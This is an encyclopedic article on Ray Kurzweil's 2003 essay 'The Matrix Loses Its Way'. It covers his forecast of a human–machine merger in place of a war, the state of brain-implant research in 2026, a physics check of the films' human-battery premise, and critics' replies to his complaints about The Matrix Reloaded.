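# Ray Kurzweil's Critique of The Matrix and The Matrix Reloaded

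## The films, the essay and its author

"The Matrix Loses Its Way" is an essay by the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil about two science-fiction films, *The Matrix* (1999) and its sequel *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003). It appeared on 19 May 2003, four days after the sequel opened in the United States. Kurzweil argued that both films wrongly depict the future of artificial intelligence as a war between humans and machines. He expected people to merge with machines instead, by joining non-biological intelligence to their own brains until nobody can clearly tell the two apart.

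The essay is also a mixed review of the films. Kurzweil admired the first film's style and ideas but rejected its outlook, and he called the second film derivative. He wrote about only these two films and had not seen how the story ended, because the third, *The Matrix Revolutions*, did not reach cinemas until 5 November 2003.

### What happens in the films

*The Matrix*, written and directed by the Wachowskis, follows Thomas Anderson, a programmer who goes by Neo among hackers and believes he is living in 1999. A rebel captain called Morpheus offers him the truth. Neo accepts and wakes in a pod with cables running into his body, one of countless people kept this way by machines. The year is about 2199. Sometime in the 21st century, people built intelligent machines, fought a war with them and lost; Morpheus does not know which side struck first. People had blackened the sky to deprive the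 machines of solar power, so the machines began to grow humans for energy, keeping them quiet with a simulation called the Matrix.

Kurzweil's argument depends on two technologies in the films. The Matrix is full-immersion virtual reality, a simulated environment that reaches all the senses and that nobody inside can tell from the real world. The captives enter it through a brain–computer interface, a socket at the back of the skull. Such interfaces read signals from neurons, send signals to them, or both. The Matrix needs both because the captives act in the simulation as well as perceive it. The Wachowskis have computers deceive the captives, but the predicament is much older than computers. In Philosophy Now's *The Matrix Reloaded*, a review of the sequel, a philosopher of film traced it to Descartes, who imagined an evil genius deceiving him about everything he perceived.

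A few humans live free in Zion, a city deep underground. Their crews hack into the Matrix to release others, and there they can bend its rules and fight in ways no real body could. Dying in the simulation still kills them. Agents, sentient programs in human form, hunt them there for the machines. Morpheus believes Neo is "the One", the liberator foretold in an old prophecy. By the end of the film, Neo can see and manipulate the simulation's code, and he destroys the chief agent, Smith.

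*Reloaded* begins about six months later. An army of machines is tunnelling towards Zion and will arrive within 72 hours. Neo fights his way to the Architect, the program that created the Matrix, and learns that the prophecy is part of the design. This is the sixth version of the Matrix. In each of the earlier five, Neo's predecessor restarted the system and picked a handful of people to repopulate Zion after its destruction. Neo refuses to do the same and goes to save Trinity, the rebel he loves. The film closes with the attack on Zion still to come. It also blurs the division between humans and machines. The Oracle, who guides the rebels, is revealed to be a program, and Smith has returned as a rogue who copies himself over both humans and agents.

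A week before Kurzweil's essay, Bruce Newman (2003) also took the films as a warning about technology. In *'Matrix' taps into deepest tech fears*, he wrote in the Mercury News that they urged people to resist technology's "chilly embrace". He found it odd that the films delivered this message through some of the most advanced computer effects in cinema, and joked that only a Luddite could fail to love them. Kurzweil also used the word Luddite, but as a criticism of the films, to mean the view that advanced technology is inherently harmful and that people are better unaltered by it. The effects team does not seem to have shared that view. John Gaeta, who supervised the effects, told Newman that fear of the "potential for bad" would not have stopped the team.

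### Kurzweil in 2003

Kurzweil was 55 when he wrote the essay and was already known for his inventions. He earned a degree in computer science and literature from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1970, then formed a company to work on pattern recognition, which includes tasks such as reading printed letters. His Kurzweil Reading Machine of 1976 was the first device to turn print into computer-spoken words for blind people. According to the National Inventors Hall of Fame's *Raymond Kurzweil*, people at the time regarded it as the most significant advance for the blind since the introduction of Braille in 1829. He received the National Medal of Technology in 1999 and entered the Hall of Fame in 2002, and by 2003 he had founded nine companies.

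Kurzweil had a second career as a forecaster. His first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), ended with the prospect of machine intelligence indistinguishable from human intelligence. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) set out the theory of technological growth on which the Matrix essay depends. *Raymond Kurzweil*, a profile by Lemelson-MIT, a prize-giving body at his old university, also lists *Are We Spiritual Machines? Ray Kurzweil vs. the Critics of Strong A.I.* (2002), to which he contributed. Kurzweil uses "strong AI" to mean AI at or beyond human intelligence. He had been defending its prospects against philosophers and scientists for some time before he wrote the Matrix essay.

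Kurzweil's work that spring helps explain why he wrote about a film. On 9 April 2003, forty days before the essay, he testified to a committee of the US Congress about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The hearing's official record, the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), opens with a briefing for members that includes a paragraph on Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), in which swarms of tiny self-replicating robots threaten humanity. The committee's staff mentioned the novel because it had brought the worries of Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, to a wider public. Since a novel had been discussed in a congressional briefing, a film that had taken more than $460 million was also worth a serious response.

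In *Wired* in April 2000, Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) could make humans an endangered species. He called for relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up a technology because it is too dangerous to develop. Kurzweil thought this hopeless. In his *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he told the committee that nanotechnology was advancing on hundreds of fronts and that nobody could give it up without giving up essentially all technology. A different response to the danger from intelligent machines was Friendly AI, the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for AI built so that its goals are good for people.

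Kurzweil and Joy had also just appeared in the same book. Glenn Yeffeth's *Taking the Red Pill*, an anthology about the first film, came out in April 2003 and is named after the pill Neo swallows to leave the simulation. (The publisher's page now gives a November date, but Newman mentioned the book on 12 May.) The anthology reprints Joy's *Wired* essay. According to the publisher's description, Kurzweil explains the trends that make the film "more prophetic than anyone suspects" and Joy describes the horrors to which those trends lead. So both men thought something like the Matrix was technically on its way, but they disagreed about whether to dread it.

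Elsewhere in the anthology, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the odds that we are living in a simulation, and the novelist Robert J. Sawyer traced the history of AI in science fiction. Peter Lloyd addressed the film's apparent technical mistakes, and the reviewer in Metapsychology's *Taking the Red Pill* found his answers "very intriguing". When Kurzweil attacked the film's technology in his essay a month later, a book to which he had contributed already contained a defence of some of it.

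### The premise behind the forecasts

Kurzweil's forecasts all rest on the premise that information technology improves exponentially, multiplying by the same factor each year rather than gaining the same amount. He told the House committee that information technologies, including computing, communications, DNA sequencing and brain scanning, generally double in capability and price-performance (what a dollar buys) each year. He called the wider pattern the law of accelerating returns. He argued that technology evolves, with each generation of tools helping to make the next, so the pattern should outlast any single trend such as the shrinking of transistors on a chip. He thought people overlook it because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. In the Matrix essay, he predicted that the next 25 years would bring as much progress as a century at the current rate.

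Kurzweil's favourite kind of illustration is a forecast that experts got wrong. He told the committee that in 1985 biochemists doubted that anyone could transcribe the human genome in 15 years, because they had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it. At a constant pace the job would take 10,000 years. But if the yearly output doubles, the running total goes 1, 3, 7, 15 ten-thousandths, and the job is finished during the fourteenth year. The project would look like a failure for the first ten years, because only about a tenth of the work would be done by then.

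The figure of a century of progress in 25 years involves a different doubling, in which the overall pace of progress doubles about once a decade. If each decade runs at the speed reached by its end, the first ten years count as 20 years of progress at the 2003 rate, the next ten count as 40, and the following five, at eight times the original speed, count as another 40, for a total of 100. The same method applied to ten decades gives 20,460 years, which matches the "twenty thousand years of progress" that Kurzweil forecast to Congress for the 21st century. This method gives a higher total than a smooth rise in pace would, because it makes the pace jump at the start of each decade. With a smooth rise, 25 years yield only about 67 years' worth of progress, and a century's worth takes about 30 years.

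A bigger difficulty than that discrepancy is that nobody has a unit for "a year of progress". Engineers can measure how much computation a dollar buys, and Kurzweil had spent two decades collecting such figures with a team of researchers. The measured trends support his expectations about computing power far better than his expectations about everything else, including what surgeons will be able to do inside a living brain. By his models, electronic and mechanical parts were also shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each linear dimension every decade. At that rate, a part one micrometre across in 2003 would measure about 32 nanometres in 2023, well within the usual definition of nanotechnology, but building a working robot takes much more than making small enough parts.

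### How the essay is built

Kurzweil had already summarized his argument for a newspaper. On 16 May, the day after *Reloaded* opened, the *Star-Ledger* of New Jersey ran an article on the film's technology, part of which survives as The Kurzweil Library's *'Matrix' virtually frames the future* (2003). In it Kurzweil predicted that virtual reality as realistic as the film's "will happen", and that by the 2030s people would spend most of their time in virtual environments. Users would not need a cable like Neo's, because the connection would be wireless. The devices he had in mind were nanobots, hypothetical robots no larger than a blood cell that would work inside the brain's capillaries. He hoped the resulting worlds would be "more open to creative human expression and experience" than the Matrix.

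The article also says that technology "won't run amok", whatever the films and Joy may suggest. It would be unfair to hold Kurzweil to that sentence, because it reads as the reporter's paraphrase and is more optimistic than anything he had told Congress five weeks earlier, when he called technology a double-edged sword and said the dangers would need continual work on defences. The *Star-Ledger* interviewed the roboticist Hans Moravec too, who expected machines to overtake people within 50 years, at which point "old-style humans" should wish them well and retire. Kurzweil instead expected people to change along with the machines, so on his account nobody would need to retire and there would be no separate sides to fight a war.

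The essay of 19 May develops this at greater length. It discusses the 1999 film more than *Reloaded*, then in cinemas, because Kurzweil thought the sequel added little. The Wachowskis had introduced the ideas he wanted to discuss in the first film: the lost war, the pods and above all the simulation. He accepted the simulation as a fair forecast but rejected the war. He also objected to details of the technology, including the use of human bodies as batteries, and to the Luddite attitude he saw beneath the story.

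The essay combines reviewing and forecasting slightly awkwardly. Kurzweil's dates for virtual reality can turn out right or wrong, and his complaint about the batteries can be checked by calculation, but no later event will settle whether *Reloaded* is derivative. He seems to have thought the essay worth keeping for more than its verdict on a film. In July 2003 he included it in *The Ray Kurzweil Reader*, a downloadable collection of 30 essays he had published since 2001. The collection also includes "The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine" and "Human Body Version 2.0", two essays about the same future that were not prompted by a film.

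## Why Kurzweil expected a merger and not a war

Kurzweil found the films' full-immersion virtual reality plausible, but not their war between humans and machines. He thought that by 2030 people would enter such virtual reality through nanobots in their brains. They could also use the nanobots to think, and he did not see how people who thought partly with machines could end up at war with machines.

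### Virtual reality from inside the brain

Everything a person sees, hears or touches reaches the brain as electrical pulses along nerve fibres. Morpheus tells Neo much the same in the first film. A device that controlled those pulses would not need a screen or headphones, because the brain would have no other evidence of what was outside. Kurzweil's essay describes how nanobots could control them:

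1. The nanobots take up positions in the capillaries, close to the nerve fibres that carry signals from the eyes, ears, skin and other sense organs.
2. In ordinary life they do nothing, and the person perceives the real world as usual.
3. When the person asks for a virtual environment, the nanobots suppress the signals from the real senses and substitute the ones that the virtual environment would produce.
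4. When the person decides to move, the nanobots intercept the command before it reaches the muscles. The real limbs stay still and a virtual body moves instead.

The last two steps have to work together. If a woman turns her head in a virtual room, the nanobots must intercept the command, keep her real neck still, and send her brain the view from the new angle and the feelings of balance and muscle tension that go with turning. They must do this fast enough that she notices no lag. The body does something a little like this in dreaming sleep, when the brainstem blocks most commands to the muscles while the brain goes on having experiences.

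Nobody had built a nanobot in 2003, so Kurzweil pointed to devices that already did some of what nanobots would have to do. Researchers at Germany's Max Planck Institute had made "neuron transistors" that could perform the three operations the scheme needs: detecting the firing of a nearby neuron, making it fire and stopping it from firing. According to Kurzweil, the researchers had used them to control a living leech's movements from a computer. He also cited two types of implant that patients were already using. Cochlear implants turn sound into signals for the auditory nerve, and implants for Parkinson's disease stimulate areas deep in the brain to reduce symptoms such as tremor.

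These examples support the principle much better than the date. A leech has only about ten thousand neurons, whereas each human optic nerve has about a million fibres. A cochlear implant can restore useful hearing with around twenty electrodes because the brain learns to interpret a crude signal, but nobody would mistake the result for normal hearing. Kurzweil was forecasting a simulation that people could not tell from the real world. Engineers would also have to learn, for every sense, which patterns of pulses stand for which experiences.

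The scheme explains why Kurzweil found the socket in Neo's neck old-fashioned. Designers were already getting rid of plugs in ordinary machines, and he thought anyone able to build the Matrix would have a wireless way into the nervous system.

### From virtual reality to merger

Kurzweil expected human thinking to be a hybrid of the biological and the non-biological by the 2040s. Virtual reality alone would not cause this merger, because a person could leave a simulation with the same mind. His argument for it began with implants. A patient who hears through a chip already has a partly electronic nervous system, and few people would call that patient less human. Nanobots could take this much further. If they can read one neuron, trigger another and signal to each other wirelessly, they can connect neurons that have no biological link, and connect neurons to computers outside the skull. Some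 of the person's thinking would then run through these new connections.

That decade follows from his premise that information technology grows exponentially while the biological brain stays roughly as it is. Suppose, for illustration, that the non-biological part adds one per cent to a person's mental capacity in 2030 and doubles every year. It overtakes the biological part in 2037 and is about 1,300 times as large as the biological part by 2047. The weak point is the assumption that a person's thinking improves in step with the computing power attached to it. A faster computer helps little if its connection to the neurons is slow, and that connection depends on surgery and biology as well as chips.

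A merger would make the war in the films hard to set up. The war requires separate human and machine populations with opposed interests, and Kurzweil expected that by the 2040s nobody would be able to tell the two apart. However, he puts human-level AI at 2029, and humans and machines would still be distinct for some years after that.

In his chapter in *Taking the Red Pill*, the companion to his essay, Kurzweil gave another reason why war is not inevitable, one that depends less on nanobots. He argued that machine thinking will derive from human thinking, and so will remain human even when it runs on something other than neurons. He still argues this way, but now uses language as his example. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), a collection of views on the future of AI, he said people had already put language and purpose inside a machine: "It did not come from Mars.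 We created that."

Present-day AI fits this argument fairly well, since language models learn mostly from what people have written. But thinking like humans would not guarantee peace, because humans have fought on both sides of every war so far, and a machine that learned from people could have learned their rivalries too. Kurzweil's argument is much stronger as a reply to the idea that machines must be alien and therefore hostile than as a reason to expect them to be friendly.

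### The telephone, the internet and control

Kurzweil's nanobots could also be used to control people. They could replace what a person sees and stop her limbs from moving, which is roughly what the machines in the film do to their captives. Kurzweil assumed that, unlike in the film, users themselves would request this. To support this, he argued that the telephone and the internet had been democratizing forces because they let people communicate without going through a central authority. He expected virtual reality to continue the trend.

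The internet's later history is less encouraging. The 2025 edition of *Freedom on the Net*, a yearly survey by the American political rights monitor Freedom House, found that internet freedom had declined worldwide for the fifteenth consecutive year. The decline began around 2010, well after Kurzweil wrote. The survey does not show that people would be freer without the internet, so he could still be right about its overall effect. But it is evidence against the idea that a decentralized network will stay out of governments' control. The stakes would be higher with nanobots, because a government that controlled them could interfere with what people see and hear, which blocking a website does not do.

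In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) raised the related problem of who would own the computers that merged minds ran on, and predicted that the very rich would keep everyone else out. Torres was criticizing Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and wrote mainly about uploading whole minds to computers. That is more drastic than adding nanobots to a living brain, but the question of ownership applies to both.

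Kurzweil has again used the example of the telephone to answer the worry about access. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'* quotes his 2024 *Guardian* interview, in which he recalled that early mobile phones were expensive and worked badly, whereas about three quarters of people now have one. This is a good answer to concerns about price, but it barely addresses control, because someone can own a phone and have no say over the network it depends on.

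### The forecast in 2026

The best-known brain–computer interface in 2026 is the implant made by Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. Vance's *The Merge* describes the operation on its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down. In January 2024 a surgeon removed a disc of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the area that plans movement. The electrodes read the activity of nearby neurons, and software uses it to move a cursor as he intends.

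Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants by 25 November 2026, according to a company statement quoted in Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The US Food and Drug Administration had just allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device, but had not approved the implant.

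Neuralink has achieved part of Kurzweil's fourth step. Its implant picks up commands to move and sends them to a computer. It does not need to hold users' real limbs still, because the users have paralysis, and it supplies no sights, sounds or sensations of touch. The implant communicates wirelessly, so Kurzweil was right that no cable would be needed. But implanting it still requires a hole in the skull, which makes it more like Neo's socket than a nanobot.

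Engineers at MIT have come much closer to the delivery method Kurzweil had in mind. *A nonsurgical brain implant enabled through a cell–electronics hybrid for focal neuromodulation* (Yadav, Lee et al., 2025) describes electronic devices that reach a mouse's brain through its blood. *New therapeutic brain implants could defy the need for surgery* (MIT News) explains that the team bonded each device to a monocyte, an immune cell that naturally travels to inflamed tissue. The cell hides the device from the immune system and carries it across the blood–brain barrier, which keeps most foreign material out of the brain. Near-infrared light from outside the head then powers the devices, which stimulate nearby neurons to within a few thousandths of a millimetre of the target.

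The MIT devices are 10 micrometres across, according to The Scientist's *Cell-Electronic Hybrid Chips Could Enable Surgery-Free Brain Implants*. A red blood cell measures about 8, so Kurzweil's forecast about size has nearly come true, but the rest of the mechanism he described is missing. The devices stimulate neurons but cannot yet read them, although the team is exploring sensing. They go to inflamed areas, whereas Kurzweil's proposal requires them beside healthy sensory nerves. They also leave the bloodstream and settle among the neurons, so the user could not easily remove them.

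Deblina Sarkar, who leads the MIT group, has medical uses in mind first and hopes to begin clinical trials within three years of the 2025 paper. In September 2026 her laboratory reported that its injectable antennas for treating brain tumours had destroyed 52 per cent of glioblastoma cells and extended survival by half in preclinical studies (Jarvis, 2026, *Injectable nanodevices could provide effective treatment for drug-resistant glioblastoma*). But Sarkar also shares some of Kurzweil's larger ambition. She was to give a talk that autumn on how such devices might change the relationship between biological and artificial intelligence, according to the MIT Media Lab's announcement, *Merging Brain and AI at the Nanoscale*.

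Reading the brain from inside its blood vessels is at an earlier stage. Imperial College London's *Engineering meets neuroscience in ARIA-funded project to monitor the brain* (2026) announced £3.66 million in November to develop miniature sensors for this. The money comes from ARIA, a British agency that funds speculative research.

In September 2026, Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a four-year-old Californian startup that wants to read and stimulate neurons with the same particles. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reported that the company plans to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose, which would avoid surgery. The particles would not be robots, since a cap containing magnetic coils would control them from outside. Subsense has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice. The cap it showed at the announcement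 was a non-working mock-up.

All this makes full-immersion virtual reality by 2030 very unlikely. Within about four years, someone would have to combine reading, stimulation and suppression in one device, spread it along the nerves of every sense, and show that it is safe in healthy people. AI may speed up the design, but trials in people still take time.

Kurzweil could answer with his story about the human genome, in which steady doubling looks like failure until near the end. Neuralink's numbers allow a rough test of that reply. The company went from one participant in January 2024 to about 30 in November 2026, doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, about four thousand people would have the implant at the end of 2030. That would be a remarkable medical success, but they would all still have needed surgery, and none would be in a virtual world unless the implant could also supply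 sensory input.

### What Kurzweil has said since

Kurzweil still expects people to merge with AI, despite slow progress towards his 2030 date. In *Our personal AI companions of the future* (2013), he reviewed Spike Jonze's *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with his operating system. (Kurzweil's website dates the review January 2013, but the film opened that December, and *Celebrated futurist Ray Kurzweil thinks Her will be a reality by 2029* (Souppouris, 2014) covered the review the following February.) At the end of *Her*, the AIs outgrow their human partners and leave. Kurzweil objected that people would not fall behind, because they would be enhancing themselves with the same technology. It would "not be us versus the machines", he wrote, whether the machines were enemies or lovers. His objection to *The Matrix* was much the same, since that story also keeps people and AI apart.

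The review also loosened the forecast. Nanobots in the brain were now expected "circa-2030s" instead of in 2030, which allows up to nine more years. Kurzweil also wrote that the merger had already begun, since he considered it arbitrary whether a computer was inside or outside the body. If a smartphone counts, the merger is certain, but only because the word now covers something that has already happened. That kind of merger would not rule out a war either, because a person with a phone is still easy to tell from a machine. Kurzweil himself seems to think the location matters, since at the Subsense event he described external devices such as smartphones as a barrier that slows people's access to AI.

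Kurzweil has returned to the stronger claim in recent interviews. He told the *Guardian* in 2024 that nanobots would enter the brain through the capillaries and that intelligence would expand a millionfold by 2045. "It is not going to be us versus AI," he said, because AI would be going inside people. On a technology podcast in 2025, summarized in TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, he repeated that "it won't be us versus AI" and predicted that people would connect to AI without surgery or wearing anything. Subsense's cap would not meet that prediction, because it has to be worn. He expects the merger even though he called the threats from AI "real and serious" in the same conversation.

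### Whether the merged person is still you

In July 2025 Kurzweil said that people with merged minds will have thoughts without being sure whether they came from their biological or computational intelligence, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* He meant this as a sign of success, but the philosopher Susan Schneider has given a reason to find it worrying.

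In a passage that Fortune reprinted from the magazine *Nautilus*, Schneider grants for the sake of argument that microchips could replace the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness and leave the person conscious. She still thinks radical enhancement is a serious risk: "After too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you." People who enhance themselves might end their own lives without knowing it. Asking the enhanced person would not reveal the death, because they would have the original's memories and would sincerely report having survived.

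The magazine's editors placed her passage next to one from Kurzweil, who was not replying to her. He said that people have always gone beyond their limits and that AI is another way to do so: "We expand how we think. That's the definition of humans."

Kurzweil's definition would not answer Schneider's question, because it describes what makes a being human and she is asking whether a particular human still exists. A granddaughter is fully human and may think far better than her grandmother did, but her existence does not keep her grandmother alive.

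Kurzweil's better answer is that the change would be gradual. Brains change throughout life, and most people accept that they are the same person they were at six, though their minds are very different. If nanobots added connections a few at a time, no single addition would look like a death. Schneider anticipates this with the phrase "too many changes", since a series of harmless steps can still add up to a large loss. Neither can say how many changes would be too many. The comparison with growing up also weakens as the non-biological part grows. An adult mind develops out of a child's, but a mind that is 1,300 parts machine to one part brain might not notice if the brain stopped working.

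The disagreement affects how reassuring the merger is as an alternative to the war in the films. Kurzweil's forecast seemed better for people than Hans Moravec's because nobody would have to step aside for the machines. If Schneider is right, there would still be no war, but the people who merged might no longer exist, and their successors would believe that everyone had survived.

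## What Kurzweil said the films got wrong, and the replies

Kurzweil rejected the war in the films because he expected a different future, but he also objected to the films themselves. His complaint about the human batteries can be settled with physics. His complaints about *Reloaded* are mostly about storytelling, and whether the films are Luddite, as he charged, depends on how one reads them.

### People as batteries

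Morpheus tells Neo that the machines get their energy from their captives. According to the transcript in Scraps from the Loft's *The Matrix (1999)*, he says a human body produces over 25,000 BTUs of heat and more electricity than a 120-volt battery. The battery comparison means little, because volts do not measure energy. A BTU, or British thermal unit, is the heat needed to warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit, about 1,055 joules, so 25,000 BTUs is about 26 megajoules. Morpheus gives no time period, but a resting adult gives off about 100 watts, or 8.6 megajoules a day, and would take about three days to produce that much heat.

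Kurzweil thought the scheme made no sense, and he was right. A body makes heat only from food, so the machines have to put in at least as much energy as they get out. That is about 6,300 kilocalories over three days, an ordinary diet. Even a perfect engine running between a body at 37°C and surroundings at 17°C can turn only about 6 per cent of the heat into useful work, so each captive would yield about 6 watts, much less than the machines could get by burning the food.

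Morpheus adds that the machines feed the living on the liquefied dead. A 70-kilogram body contains roughly 700 megajoules of food energy, enough to keep one person alive for less than three months. If captives live for 70 years, the dead supply only about 0.3 per cent of the food the living need. The machines would need another source for the rest, and crops would not grow under a blackened sky.

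The film includes better sources of energy than human bodies. Morpheus says that the machines combine body heat with "a form of fusion". Fusion releases millions of times as much energy as burning the same mass of fuel, so the machines would not need people for power. They could also have used the Earth's heat, since Zion lies deep underground because it is still warm there.

Some critics do not read the batteries as engineering. *Forget the Red Pill* (Niessen, 2022) quotes the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, who argued that the machines need people in the way an economy does. Share prices, for example, exist only because thousands of people trade with one another, even though they look like objective facts. This reading makes the premise more interesting, but Morpheus supports the premise with figures, so it is fair to check them.

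### Brains as processors

Peter Lloyd tried to rescue the premise in "Glitches in the Matrix", his essay in *Taking the Red Pill*, by proposing that the machines use their captives' spare brainpower to control fusion reactors. The energy would then come from fusion, and Morpheus would have misunderstood what the pods are for. The idea also helps explain why the captives have simulated lives. Their bodies would give off heat without a simulation, but machines that used their brains would have a reason to keep those brains active.

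Kurzweil answered that brains are too slow. The connections between neurons perform about 200 calculations a second, which he said was 10 million times slower than electronics. But this is not enough to refute Lloyd, because Kurzweil also estimated that a whole brain performs 2×10^16 calculations a second. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection. A circuit 10 million times as fast as one connection performs 2 billion calculations a second, so it would take 10 million such circuits to match one brain.

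The machines also have billions of captive brains, according to Agent Smith. If the simulation left only one per cent of each brain free, a billion captives would still supply as much computation as 10 million whole brains. Each step in a brain takes five milliseconds, which would be too slow for some jobs. A reactor, for example, might need faster corrections. But the machines could use electronics for quick reactions and the brains for planning.

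A better objection is that the brain's architecture is fixed. Evolution shaped human brains for seeing, moving and dealing with other people, and a spare patch of visual cortex is not a general-purpose computer. A brain also learns by slowly altering its connections, rather than by loading a new program in seconds as a computer does. In the film, though, the operator Tank loads jujitsu straight into Neo's head. If the rebels can write a skill into a brain, presumably the machines can too.

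The machines' own intelligence is a harder problem for Lloyd's explanation. They already simulate a world detailed enough to fool billions of people, which surely takes more computing than running reactors does. They would use a great deal of computation on the Matrix to gain a smaller amount in a less convenient form. Lloyd's explanation gives the captives a use in principle, but not one that would justify keeping them.

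### The telephone lines

The rebels talk to their ship on mobile phones, yet they have to reach a land line to leave the Matrix. Kurzweil found this as old-fashioned as the socket in Neo's neck. Lloyd explains that a land line supplies a network address. That is reasonable, since a land line, unlike a mobile phone, stays in one place in the simulation.

The Wachowskis gave fans different reasons, quoted in Matrix Resolutions' *Seldomly Asked Questions*. They felt so much information needed "a significant portal", and that rebels who wanted to stay hidden would use run-down places with little traffic. Lloyd's answer is better. The telephone line is part of the simulation, so it can carry whatever the program allows, and the ship connects to the Matrix by a broadcast signal anyway. The Wachowskis may have been thinking mainly about the story, since they said hard lines "better described" the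 portals. A fixed telephone also gives characters a place to reach during a chase, as when Trinity runs from the agents at the start of the first film.

### The complaints about *Reloaded*

Kurzweil thought The Matrix Reloaded had lost most of what he admired in the first film. He complained that the rules of the Matrix now changed arbitrarily, and that characters who could fly or pass through solid matter kept fighting with their fists. He also thought the plot was neglected, the characters flat and the philosophy weak.

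The first film offers some defence of the changing rules. During Neo's training, Morpheus tells him that the simulation's rules are like those of any computer system, and that some can be bent and others broken. Lloyd took the same approach in a second essay, "Glitches Reloaded", which looks for technical explanations of the sequel's puzzles. Real software gives its users different powers. An administrator can delete files that a guest cannot open, so it is consistent for Neo to be able to fly when other people cannot.

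Neo's powers are harder to explain outside the simulation. Near the end of *Reloaded*, he stops several machines in the real world by raising his hand. The film does not explain how, though one could suppose that his implants transmit by radio. Thomas Wartenberg, the philosopher who reviewed the film for *Philosophy Now*, wanted a better reason than "he is the one" even for Neo's power to alter the Matrix.

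A technical explanation cannot answer the complaint about the fights. Neo battles dozens of copies of Smith and then flies away, which he could have done at the start. Lloyd's method might explain how Neo flies, but not why he stayed to fight. The Los Angeles Times' *Rooting for the robot*, published six days after Kurzweil's essay, argued that the same scene fizzles because viewers soon realize that nothing can hurt Neo. The fights were more frightening in the first film, where Morpheus warned Neo that everyone who had stood and fought an agent had died.

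The newspaper also agreed with Kurzweil about the characters, and described Neo and his companions as "sleek but soulless". It suggested that Neo had become hard to tell from the machines he was fighting, while Smith, with his jokes and grudges, had more personality. The newspaper did not credit the Wachowskis with planning this reversal, although a film could do a lot with it. It said the series stopped being fun when Neo changed.

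Erik Davis reviewed *Reloaded* more sympathetically a week before Kurzweil, in Salon's *The Matrix Way of Knowledge* (2003). He admitted that many sequences drag and that the pacing is uneven. But he enjoyed the heavy dialogue that other reviewers thought got in the way of the fun, writing that "for some of us, it is the fun."

Davis also liked how the sequel complicated the story. The first film set truthful rebels against a single enemy. In *Reloaded*, Morpheus may be a fanatic, and the Matrix is full of programs with competing aims. Davis compared Neo's flying to lucid dreaming, in which sleepers realize they are dreaming and often try to fly right away. If the film works like a dream, its shifting rules matter less. Davis suspected the Architect's speech would not make sense in the end, but he did not mind.

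Kurzweil minded because he was judging the films partly as forecasts, and a forecast has to make sense. Much of this disagreement is a matter of taste. Wartenberg's criticism of the philosophy is harder for Davis to answer, because it concerns how the film presents its ideas. In the first film, viewers take the simulated world for the real one until Neo learns the truth, so they are deceived along with him. In *Reloaded*, viewers only listen as characters discuss whether people's choices are already determined. Wartenberg considered the subject important but thought a film should do more with it than put it into dialogue.

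Kurzweil's complaint about the plot was partly premature, because he was judging half a story. The Wachowskis shot *Reloaded* and *Revolutions* together, and the third film begins where the second stops. However, the third film did little to improve the sequel's reputation. SF Encyclopedia's *Matrix, The* praises how the Wachowskis coordinated two films, nine animated shorts and a video game in 2003, but says none of them matched the original in intellectual ambition or impact.

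### The Luddite charge

To support his charge that the films are Luddite, Kurzweil pointed out that the trouble begins with the birth of AI, that the rebels praise humans unaltered by technology, and that the films present old telephones and gears fondly. He also objected that, in practice, rebels without technology comparable to their enemy's would lose.

The films more or less agree with the practical objection. Cypher, one of Morpheus's crew, advises Neo to run when he sees an agent, as the others do, and the machines have already destroyed Zion five times. But the rebels do fight with advanced technology. They enter the Matrix through implants that the machines put in them, and they disable machines with electromagnetic pulses. They also load skills into their brains, and Tank admiringly calls Neo "a machine" after he spends ten hours absorbing martial arts this way.

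Tank is also the film's best example of pride in being unaltered. He calls himself a "home-grown human", and has no sockets because he was born in Zion. Without them he cannot enter the Matrix, so he stays on the ship and operates the equipment. The machines altered everyone who goes in to fight, including Neo, the film's saviour. If the film were meant to show that people are better unaltered, Neo would probably have a body like Tank's.

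The birth of AI does lead to disaster in the story, but the machines are not clearly to blame, since they may not have struck first. In a 1999 online session with fans, excerpted in *Q&A RELOADED* (2003), the Wachowskis said they had written the history of the war in some detail and hoped to tell it in an anime series.

They eventually did so in "The Second Renaissance", part of *The Animatrix*, the 2003 collection of animated shorts. It shows humans mistreating their robots and later attacking the nation the robots have founded. The collection came out on DVD in June, but Salon mentioned on 12 May that clips from it were on the official website.

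The best answer to Kurzweil is a scene in *Reloaded* that his essay never mentions. Councillor Hamann, one of Zion's leaders, takes Neo down to the machinery that supplies the city. Hamann observes that these machines keep the people of Zion alive while other machines are coming to kill them. Neo replies that the difference is control, since people could shut Zion's machines down if they wanted to. Hamann agrees that they could even smash them, but says they would then have to think about their light, heat and air. His remark about smashing machines recalls the original Luddites, English textile workers who did just that, but the scene rejects the Luddite view that Kurzweil attributed to the film. Davis cited the same scene when he wrote that the films "are not neo-Luddite propaganda".

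Kurzweil had a point about the gears. Davis described Zion's machinery as a throwback to the last century, and called Neo's idea that humans control it a "19th century romance". The films clearly present old machines as more attractive than new ones. But that is nostalgia, and a person can prefer old machines without believing that advanced technology is inherently harmful. Hamann's questions suggest that the Wachowskis had noticed the nostalgia themselves.

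Hamann's scene, the rebels' implants and Morpheus's account of the war had all been shown in cinemas by 19 May 2003. Kurzweil could therefore have known that the films were less hostile to technology than he claimed, even without seeing how the story ended.

### What the later films added

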